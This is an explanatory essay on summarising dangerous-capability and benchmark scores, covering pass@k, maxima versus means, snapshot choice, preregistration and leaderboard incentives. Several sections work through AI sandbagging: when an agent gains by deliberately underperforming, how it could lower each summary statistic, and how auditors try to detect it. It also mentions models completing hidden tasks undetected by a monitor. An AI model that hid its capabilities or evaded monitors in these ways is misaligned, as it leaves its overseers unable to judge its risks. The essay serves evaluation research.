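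The restrictions can hurt a developer's business. In June 2026 Anthropic made the unrestricted Mythos 5 available only to a small number of trusted partners, and everyone else got the safeguarded Fable 5. In September, the next version scored high enough on cybersecurity that Anthropic added further safeguards to the public Fable 5.1 and acknowledged that these would block some harmless requests. Fable 5.1 passes most blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so on cybersecurity tasks its customers get roughly the older model's performance. If the new version had scored lower, Anthropic might not have had to limit its product in this way.

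In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) work out when a system would do best to score low on purpose. In their model, an agent takes 50 tests in a row and earns more points for more dangerous answers. If its running total reaches a limit, the evaluators remove it and it loses everything it has earned. If it stays under the limit, they release it and it can keep earning points without supervision. The longer that later period lasts, the more points the agent will give up during the tests to reach it.

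In their simulations, the most dangerous answer earns 78.4 points on average and the safest earns 2.4. An agent that always chose the most dangerous answer would pass a limit of 200 points after about three answers, while one that always chose the safest would finish with about 120 points. Under that limit, the best strategy soon switches to mostly safe answers. Under a limit of 1,000, it starts with roughly 5 to 10 of the most dangerous answers and then mixes in less dangerous ones.

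Limiting the total of 50 scores also limits their mean, here to 4 or 20 points. Under the 20-point limit, the agent can pass despite giving several very dangerous answers. The maximum score would have revealed those answers, but an agent that knew the evaluators were using the maximum would have avoided them.

### Snapshots and attempts in company reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds that call for stronger protections. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described testing many snapshots of the model against these thresholds. Some had full safety training, while "helpful-only" snapshots lacked it and so were less likely to refuse. Different snapshots did best in different areas. Anthropic counted every snapshot's scores, and many of its published dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

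For ordinary benchmarks, the card averages trials of the final model. For example, it reports CyberGym, a cybersecurity test it lists under general capabilities, at pass@1, but it reports Cybench, a cybersecurity test for dangerous capabilities, at pass@30.

Later cards describe a different default. For Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic took scores from the final snapshot, with safeguards on, unless it specified otherwise. It still tested several snapshots but based its risk decision on the release candidates and the trend during training. Anthropic described the same approach for Opus 5 in July. Neither description repeats the rule of counting every snapshot's score.

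The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also uses the final snapshot by default. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. Refusals were lowering scores on the tests for known biological weapons, so several of those scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that snapshot sometimes refused or underperformed. The tests for novel biological weapons used the final snapshot.

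The change matters when snapshots score differently. If five snapshots score 50, 58, 62, 54 and 51 on a danger test, the Opus 4.6 rule gives 62 and the later default gives 51. The 51 describes the product better, because nobody outside the company will use the third snapshot, which scored 62. But if the ability fell late in training because the model forgot something or began to hold back, a little more training might restore it, so 62 would be the safer estimate.

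Other companies made different choices in 2025. The table uses a comparison from that July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

| Company | Cybersecurity | Biology | Self-improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | pass@30 | pass@5 on long virology tasks | Not listed |
| OpenAI | pass@12 | consensus@32 on multiple-choice questions | Often pass@1 |
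| Google DeepMind | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| xAI | No tests reported | No tests reported | No tests reported |

Consensus@32 scores the most common of a model's 32 answers to each question. The choice of k in pass@k makes a large difference when success is rare. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts scores 79% at pass@30, 46% at pass@12, 23% at pass@5 and 5% at pass@1. Readers therefore can't compare Anthropic's figures with OpenAI's without adjusting for the number of attempts.

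The version tested matters as well. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safety guardrails, and xAI to publish the tests it had run. Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

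Testers also face the choice between the best and worst result when they try several settings. On one test, Anthropic measured how often a model completed a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. The older Mythos Preview was tested with an older monitor and equivalently tuned prompts, and it succeeded 15% of the time in both settings. Mythos 5.1 looks better than Mythos Preview at evading the monitor if its higher score is used, and slightly worse if its lower score is used.

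### How many successes a model must throw away

Suppose a model would succeed on 60% of its attempts at each task, but deliberately fails a random half of the attempts that would have succeeded. Its mean score falls to 30%. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or 2.8%, so its pass@10 is still 97%.

If p is the honest success rate and f is the share of successes thrown away, then for independent attempts

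pass@k = 1 − (1 − p(1 − f))^k

The table applies this formula to a model with p = 60%.

| Successes thrown away | Mean (pass@1) | pass@10 | pass@30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 6% | 46% | 84% |
| 98% | 1.2% | 11% | 30% |
| 99.5% | 0.3% | 3% | 9% |

To score below 10%, the model has to deliberately fail about 83% of the attempts it would otherwise pass under the mean, 98% under pass@10 and 99.4% under pass@30. An occasional accidental success hardly affects the mean but can reveal the model's capability under pass@30.

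The worst-case score is useless here because a model can bring it to zero by deliberately failing once. Even the honest model solves a task ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time.

A model can also easily lower its consensus score. With two possible answers and ties broken at random, the honest model gets about 87% of questions right under consensus@32. If the model deliberately fails half of the attempts it would have gotten right, its score falls to about 1%, because the wrong answer is usually the more common one. With more options, the wrong attempts may be spread over several answers, leaving the right answer the most common, but a sandbagging model could prevent that by always choosing the same wrong answer.

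Some thresholds are in effect worst-case scores. One test in the Mythos 5.1 card covers ten pathogens, and Anthropic set its "low concern" level at meeting all five grading criteria for all ten. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen. A model that could meet them for all ten could stay below that level by failing on just one. Anthropic plans to drop the test for a different reason. It doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work.

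### How a maximum can still come out low

The protection from pass@10 depends on the attempts being independent. If the model instead deliberately fails every attempt at half of the tasks, its mean is again 30%, but its pass@10 is about 50% instead of 97%. More attempts won't help, because pass@1000 would also be about 50%. The results would look the same if the model really couldn't do half of the tasks. If it fails every attempt at every task, the mean, median and maximum are all zero.

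Testing several snapshots helps somewhat, because a snapshot from before the model started to sandbag would still show the ability. But snapshots share most of their training, so testing ten that all sandbag provides little more evidence than testing one.

The developer can lower a maximum without any help from the model by running fewer tests, just as extra private tests can raise the best score on a leaderboard. For the model that succeeds on 5% of attempts, cutting the attempts per task from 30 to 5 lowers the reported score from 79% to 23%. Leaving out the third of the five snapshots lowers the maximum from 62 to 58, which could be enough to stay under a threshold of 60. Every published score would be accurate, and readers would have no way to know what the result of the missing test would have been.

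A maximum protects better than a mean against a model that fails some attempts on purpose, but a developer can lower it by running too few attempts. A mean doesn't have this weakness, so publishing both, with the number of attempts, covers more ways to cheat than publishing either alone.

Low effort, deliberate or not, can also reduce a score. ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in attacking 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, includes a countermeasure that prompts the model to keep trying if it stops early without taking full control. Anthropic ran five trials per flaw with these prompts and five in which the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. Its metrics include the mean number of steps completed, which for Mythos 5.1 was 11.80 out of 16 in the uninterrupted condition, and the number of runs that gained full control. The prompts should help against a model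 that gives up early, but a model can keep working and still fail on purpose.

### Looking for sandbagging

Language models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. Dyer and colleagues report that van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that frontier models can hide dangerous abilities on tests while still performing well elsewhere. This doesn't show how often models sandbag without being told to.

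Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, examined whether investigators could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that could mislead the second team.

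In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They then classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

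After training on a single correct demonstration from the test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. The honest models' scores sometimes rose as well, so an increase didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Training on demonstrations from other tests, where the models weren't sandbagging, didn't restore their full performance.

For a danger test, restoring the ability may be enough, because the tester needs to know what the model can do more than why it scored low before. If a single demonstration raises an honest model's score, the higher figure is still relevant, because a malicious user could supply a demonstration too. I therefore think training before the test is more promising than any choice of summary, since it can expose a model that fails every attempt. But the evidence comes from one team and two sandbagging models built from the same base model. Taylor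 and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals may be harder to restore. The method also needs a correct demonstration, which may not exist for a task that no human expert can do.

Another approach is to look for scores that are too low to result from ignorance. Psychologists use this method to detect patients who fake memory problems. On two-option questions, someone who knows nothing will be right about half the time, so a much lower score suggests that they know the answers and are avoiding them.

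Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform. The questions covered four subjects and had ten options each, so random guessing would score 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below that. The lowest score was 15.6%, from Llama-3-8B on law, compared with 26.4% without the instruction. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. Llama followed it by favouring the fifth and sixth options regardless of which option was correct, and these made up 58% of its answers.

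The other two models could avoid correct answers when the instruction was more specific. Qwen-2.5-7B's economics score fell from 54.6% to 2.4% when it was told to pick the least likely answer. A below-chance score can reveal deliberate avoidance, but a more careful sandbagger could guess at random and score about 10%, the same as an honest model that knew nothing. Cacioli suggests also checking whether the model's preferred answer positions change, which would have exposed Llama. These were small models following explicit instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would sandbag.

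Other methods use the model's weights or the order of its scores. Dyer and colleagues cite a finding by Tice and colleagues that adding a little random noise to a sandbagging model's weights can improve its scores. Noise should normally make a model worse, so an improvement is suspicious. Dyer and colleagues' own test uses only the sequence of scores, so outside evaluators could use it without access to the weights. In their simulation, for example, the agent with the looser limit starts with dangerous answers and gives safer ones as its total approaches the limit.

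Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging by Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, which is mildly reassuring. However, Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing hidden tasks undetected. These abilities make a clean monitoring result weaker evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

### From a small test to a million responses

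Even without sandbagging, a test may be too small to show a rare danger. If a model gives a seriously dangerous response once in every 100,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses has about a 1% chance of including one, while ten million responses from the released model would include about 100. If a test of 1,000 responses finds no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

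Engineers use extreme value theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Testers can use it to learn more from a small test, but they need a graded measurement of each response instead of a yes or no. Language models provide such measurements because they assign a probability to each word they might write. Testers can use these probabilities to estimate the chance that a prompt produces a particular dangerous response, even if that response never appears during the test.

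Suppose testers estimate the chance of a dangerous response to each of 1,000 prompts. The chance is 0.1% for the riskiest prompt, 0.01% for the tenth riskiest and 0.001% for the hundredth riskiest, so the risk is inversely proportional to rank. If the same pattern holds for larger numbers of prompts, the testers can forecast the risk of dangerous responses after release, when the system gives one response to each prompt.

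| Prompts | Chance for the riskiest prompt | Expected dangerous responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0075 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | Close to 100% | 14 |

The original test would almost certainly show no dangerous responses. Multiplying its average risk by a million would predict seven or eight dangerous responses, about half the number in the last row. This prediction is too low because the average leaves out prompts riskier than any in the test.

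Like a maximum, this forecast uses the top of the distribution, but it relies on many high results, so one bad measurement affects it less. It assumes that the pattern continues far beyond the data and that the test prompts resemble what users will ask. A developer could lower the forecast by choosing tame prompts. The forecast would also be too low if the model recognised the test and behaved more safely throughout, because every probability would fall.

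### False alarms

The main objection to maxima is that they exaggerate danger. Suppose a model's true score on a danger test is 77%, the threshold is 80%, and the standard error is 3 points. One snapshot would cross the threshold by luck about 16% of the time. The highest of five equally good snapshots would cross it 58% of the time, assuming independent errors. The problem is much worse on four-option multiple-choice questions, where random guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%. A consensus rule makes more sense for those questions, even though a sandbagger can push its result down more easily.

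One success in 30 attempts may also be little use to an attacker who can't tell which attempt succeeded. Someone attacking a computer can usually see whether the attack worked, but a novice may not be able to tell a good biology protocol from a bad one. In the expert tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A pass@30 score therefore overstates the help such a novice would get.

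However, a missed danger usually does far more harm than a false alarm. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why maximum scores may deserve extra weight in danger tests. A single response containing dangerous chemical or biological information could do serious harm, and the best result may be an early sign of what the model could do with better tools. A false alarm is also easier to correct, because retesting the snapshot that crossed the threshold removes most of the effect of luck. But a lower score on the retest could also come from sandbagging, so testers should read the record of the original success before dismissing it.

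How much one success proves depends on how testers check it. On ExploitBench, the grading software replays each attack under several random memory layouts, so an attack that depends on a lucky guess should fail. A single success under those conditions is good evidence of ability, and much stronger evidence than a high grade from a judge that the model may have fooled.

Expert ratings fall in between. Anthropic asked experts to rate from 0 to 4 how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan an attack. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a rating of 3, and a third expert gave it 0. The mean is 2 and the maximum is 3. The 0 could reflect a poor model, a poor prompt or a hard scenario, and averaging it in makes the model look less dangerous than two of the three experts thought. Anthropic described the maximum when it noted that no expert had yet rated any of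 its models at the level of a world-leading specialist.

Frequent alarms may also lead developers to stop basing their decisions on the score. Anthropic had planned to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automating AI research if the model scored below certain levels. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels, and Anthropic then ruled out the threshold mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The employees may well have been right, since short benchmark tasks are a poor guide to months of research. But the decision depended on the judgement of people whose company wanted to release the model, and no choice of summary could prevent that.

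### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM is a standard for how developers report tests for dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, each with a minimum level and a level for full credit.

STREAM calls for the most relevant summary statistics, such as the mean, the maximum or both, and full credit requires a reason for the choice. It also calls for a measure of uncertainty and the number of test runs, which readers need to judge a maximum.

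Other criteria make it harder to lower scores unnoticed. The developer must say which versions of the model it tested, which safeguards were on and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability. For full credit, that account must include any limits on time and computing. If the developer didn't test the released version, full credit also requires an estimate of how much that version's abilities differ from those of the versions tested. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards, partly because removing them doesn't always raise the score. On two of OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher.

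*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, and all three came out before STREAM did. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, partly or fully, by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. None of the reports gave example questions or full details of how the testers brought out the model's abilities, and none specified what results would prove the company's conclusion wrong.

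Without the second of these, readers can't tell a weak model from a weak test. Gaps in the other details can mislead them too. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. When the test's creators used their recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference the easier format had hidden. Google DeepMind's report left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although on one test the humans had taken a harder version.

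STREAM grades only the reporting of a test, so a developer can get full credit for a badly designed test by describing it fully. It also lets the developer choose the summary, which can change the conclusion. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a score below 60% on a laboratory test counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill. In another, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs and reaches 68.8% in its best run. If the 60% limit applied to that model, its mean would fall below the limit, but its maximum would exceed it and more testing would be needed.

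## Whether fixing the rule in advance matters more than the rule

STREAM lets developers choose their own summary. Some would say the choice hardly matters, because any summary is safe if the developer chooses it before seeing any results and then discloses every run, and no summary is safe otherwise.

### Two winners from ten scores

Suppose the developer whose five checkpoints scored 50, 58, 62, 54 and 51 wants to beat a rival whose checkpoints scored 57, 49, 56, 57 and 58.

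| Summary | Developer's model | Rival | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final score | 51 | 58 | Rival |
| Best-of-n | 62 | 58 | Developer's model |
| Mean | 55 | 55.4 | Rival |
| Worst-case score | 50 | 49 | Developer's model |
| Average of the last three | 55.7 | 57 | Rival |

The developer can publish the best scores and say they show what each model can do, or publish the worst scores and say they show reliability. The rival can claim first place under any of the other three rules. Neither company has to run new tests or misstate a result.

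Choosing the rule after seeing the scores helps a developer even when the models are equally good. Suppose two models have five scores each, and all ten vary independently around the same level. Under a rule fixed beforehand, each model has a 50% chance of leading. A developer who can choose afterwards between the final score and the best score fails only if the rival leads on both. The rival has the highest of the ten scores half the time, and in 60% of those cases it also has the better final score. The developer therefore has a 70% chance of leading under at least one rule. Adding the worst score as a third option raises this to 81%.

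Real leaderboards also leave room to choose a rule that favours a particular model. Gilda and Gilda ranked 22 models on HELM Capabilities by their mean score over five tests and by their lowest score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fifth by mean score and twelfth by lowest score, because it scored only 0.28 on a maths test called Omni-MATH.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has tried fixing the rule in advance. Researchers who run a clinical trial name its primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the treatment, in a public registry. This makes it harder for them to measure many things and then present the most favourable one as the main result, a practice called outcome switching.

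*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after registration became standard. It covered 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Kaplan and Irvin chose trials costing more than $500,000 a year because researchers publish nearly all of these, so unpublished failures were unlikely to distort the comparison.

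| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |

Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to make that the primary outcome, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, about the same share as before 2000.

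Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop, and they considered several other explanations. The later trials didn't use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them tested the treatment against a placebo, as did 60% of the earlier ones. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

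A change in what the trials measured can't explain much of the drop. Early trials may have more often measured things that respond easily to treatment, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery. But in a rough sorting of the listed trials, success also fell among those that measured deaths or clinical events such as strokes, from 7 of 14 trials to 1 of 21.

The dates are a bigger problem for the registration explanation. The law that created the registry dates from 1997, and 12 of the 25 later trials were first funded before then. Registration could have limited what those researchers reported, but not how they designed their trials. Benefits are also uncommon in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 of 120, or 28%. I think the heart trials are good evidence that researchers often have a favourable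 outcome they could switch to, and weaker evidence of how often they switched.

Before registration, researchers could also change the threshold for significance after seeing the data, or combine several outcomes into one that favoured the treatment. Such steps are called questionable research practices because they mislead readers without any invented data. An AI developer can do much the same by moving the pass mark on a danger test or choosing which benchmarks go into an average. Singh and colleagues found that some developers could also retract Chatbot Arena scores they disliked.

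### What a fixed rule leaves open

Even a fixed rule with full disclosure leaves some selection bias in a leaderboard's top score. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), halving this bias takes about four times as many tasks. The paper advises developers to claim a record only if their lead is larger than the bias.

Developers can also train for a rule they know in advance. Gordienko and colleagues assumed this when they counted the tasks needed to take first place.

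Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, accept that developers will respond to the rule and work out which rule would make them respond usefully. They use a principal-agent model, a standard economic tool for situations where one party sets a reward and another decides how to work for it. A benchmark designer publishes a weight for each test item, and a lab decides how much to spend on improving its performance on each one. The lab pays for its effort and dislikes risk, since an expensive training run may not raise the score.

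In the simplest case, the items' scores vary independently and no kind of training improves more than one item. The best weight for each item is then

weight = value × improvability / (improvability + caution × noise)

Value is what society gains from each extra point on the item. Improvability is how many points the lab will add for each unit of weight. Noise is the variance of the item's score, and caution is how strongly the lab dislikes risk. The table shows the formula's results for two equally valuable items, with caution set to 1.

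| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 1 | 1 |
| Improvability | 4 | 1 |
| Noise | 1 | 4 |
| Best weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Points gained at the best weights | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Points gained if both weights are 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

After subtracting effort and risk, the best weights produce a net benefit of 1.7. Equal weights produce at most 1.25, when both are set to 0.5. At that weight, item 2 reduces the net benefit because its effort and risk outweigh the improvement. If item 2 were three times as valuable, its best weight would rise to 0.6.

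The model gives an item more weight if it is easy to improve, on the assumption that a higher score reflects a real gain in the ability behind it. But easy improvement also makes a score easy to game. If the lab can raise item 1 by having the system memorise the answers, those points have almost no value, and the best weight for the item falls to almost zero. The formula is therefore useful only if the designer knows how much of an improvement is real.

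Haupt and colleagues also estimated the three quantities for OLMES, a collection of multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU. A 10% improvement cost about $385 for an item near the cheap end and about $36,000 for one near the expensive end. Fine-tuning on example answers was the cheapest method for half of the items, so a plain average would push labs towards that kind of training. HellaSwag, one of the tests, was about three times as noisy as MMLU after adjusting for difficulty.

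These estimates come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The values come from a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. By that standard, every maths item was worse than some general-knowledge item, a result that scientists or students might reject. Haupt and colleagues didn't publish a set of weights, which would have required choosing a figure for the lab's caution.

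### When the ranking still follows quality

Many developers usually compete for places on a leaderboard. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, model this as a game in which each developer has an AI model with some true quality and can pay for extra training that raises only its benchmark score. Rewards depend on rank. They look for a Nash equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing only its own training.

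Suppose the better of two models scores 80 and the other 79, and first place is worth 10 more than second. If the second developer can gain two points by spending 3 on training for the benchmark, it will do so and take the lead. The first developer then trains too and regains first place. The second developer's spending now gains it nothing, so it stops, and the first developer has no reason to continue either. The cycle can then begin again. If overtaking costs 12 instead, neither developer trains for the benchmark and the better model stays first.

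Chen and colleagues proved more generally that in any equilibrium, nobody does benchmark-specific training and the ranking follows true quality. But an equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbouring models in the ranking, overtaking costs at least as much as the higher place is worth. Otherwise the competition never settles, and the ranking on a given day may depend on who trained most recently. An unsettled competition is most likely when models have nearly equal scores, as on very easy or very hard tests.

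*Strategic Ranking* (2021) reached a more reassuring result for contests such as college admissions, finding that competition leaves applicants' ranks unchanged. But its model treats applicants as a continuous population, whereas a leaderboard has a limited number of developers, so a small gain by one can swap two places.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the test's subject before scoring it, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did to compare older and newer models. Further training then brings smaller gains, so a model needs much more of it to overtake another. Chen and colleagues tried this on five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, using a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without the extra training, 18 more training steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had 3,000 steps of the extra training,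 changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 more.

The second figure is an extrapolation from curves fitted to the first 3,000 steps, so its exact value means little. The five models come from one family, and Chen and colleagues used model size as a proxy for true quality. The proof assumes that developers know each other's quality and that scores contain no noise. The method takes extra computing and requires permission to train each model, which a company may refuse. It may also reward models that adapt quickly during the test over those that were better beforehand.

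Competition may settle more easily if rewards rise gradually with performance. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among abilities such as coding and maths, each trying to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. An equilibrium exists if the returns on investment diminish fast enough, but it can fail to exist if a tiny lead wins nearly every comparison, which is close to what happens when rewards depend on rank. This suggests that publishing ratings without ranks could make competition slightly more stable, although readers would probably work out the ranks themselves.

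Raman and colleagues also studied Arena ratings for 422 models. For every 10 points that a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next top model improved by an extra 4.8 points in that category. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. They didn't test whether the ranking followed true quality. But in Chen and colleagues' model, smaller gaps make overtaking easier, so a stable and correct ranking has probably become harder to maintain, unless the rewards for moving up have shrunk too.

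### What each remedy removes and costs

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declare the summary beforehand | Choice of the most flattering rule | Hidden runs and training for the test | A badly chosen rule stays in force |
| Publish every attempt | Selection of lucky runs | Training for the test | Reveals the questions and any dangerous answers |
| Sealed test run by a third party | Training on the questions, hidden runs and choice of harness | Luck and faulty questions | New tasks every time |
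| Draw the summary at random afterwards | Tuning for one rule | Anything that raises every summary | Scores are hard to compare between rounds |
| Draw the tasks at random afterwards | Training only for the published tasks | Gradual leaks | Noisier scores |

Declaring the summary takes little effort, and a developer can make a similar declaration about its models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes that developers rank their own variants and that the leaderboard then correct any score that contradicts the ranking. If a developer ranks variant A above variant B, but A is rated 1480 and B is rated 1500, the leaderboard cuts B's rating to 1480, so a lucky result for B can't lift the developer above A's rating.

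However, honest ranking can hurt the developer. If A is a closed model with no chance of leading the main leaderboard, and B could lead a separate leaderboard for open models, an unlucky rating for A would hold B back. The developer may therefore rank B first even though A is better. The paper's solution is to ignore the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to tell the two apart.

If a developer publishes the results of every attempt, declaring a summary in advance matters less, because readers can calculate whichever one they want. But outsiders can't check that the list is complete when the developer runs the tests itself. Publishing every score while a contest is still open would also defeat Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which works by withholding scores that aren't clear improvements.

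A sealed exam combines a public rule with secret questions. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a version in which the organisers announce the scoring rules and computing limits in advance but keep even the types of task secret. They also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed tasks beforehand, so that anyone can later confirm that the tasks didn't change. Developers commit to one version of their model before the test begins. The organisers run every model with the same harness, then publish the tasks and code so that others can check the results.

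Fresh questions can change scores substantially. Cruz and Aji cite a study in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on new school maths problems written to match a popular test. But keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones before they affect the scores. On the original version of that maths test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. On a corrected version, Llama made eight times as many as Claude. The organisers of a sealed exam would have to fix such faults afterwards and rerun every model, as Cruz and Aji recommend.

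Replacing the questions after each exam may become expensive. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) point out that a question distinguishes between the best models only if it is near the limit of what they can do, and few experts can write such questions. They predict that the cost will rise faster and faster as models improve, but this prediction follows from their model's assumption about the cost of hard questions. Like Cruz and Aji, they recommend keeping the questions private and the procedure public.

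The third party also has to be independent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that a tester may become less reliable if its income comes from the companies it tests. It compares such testers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated.

Drawing the summary at random would discourage developers from tuning for any one rule. Suppose a cheat raises the third of the developer's five checkpoints from 62 to 90, and a random draw picks one of the five summaries in the first table. The reported score rises by 8.6 points on average, compared with 28 if the rule were always to report the best score. But the score wouldn't rise at all under a fixed rule of reporting the final or worst score, so the draw protects less well than choosing the right rule for the threat.

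There is a better case for drawing the tasks at random. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an evaluator that can't test everything that matters. Suppose the evaluator has tests for English and maths but none for Swahili. If it publishes its list of tests, a developer who cares only about the score has no reason to improve the model's Swahili. If it keeps the list secret and draws from it after the developer has finished training, a developer who thinks Swahili might come up has a reason to prepare.

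The benefit depends on what the developer believes. Drawing tasks from a published list would only encourage training on the whole list. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because each round reveals some of the tasks. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting harm that grows in proportion to m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number that matter. The table assumes that N is 400, a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the developer starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter.

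| Tasks drawn per round | Standard error of the score | Limit on harm after ten rounds, as a share of its maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 points | 2% |
| 4 | 10 points | 9% |
| 32 | 3.4 points | 44% |

Drawing 32 tasks gives a reasonable score but reveals much more than drawing a single task, which gives a nearly useless score. The evaluator can safely draw more tasks if it keeps finding and filling gaps in its list. That takes work, and Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers were producing hundreds a year.
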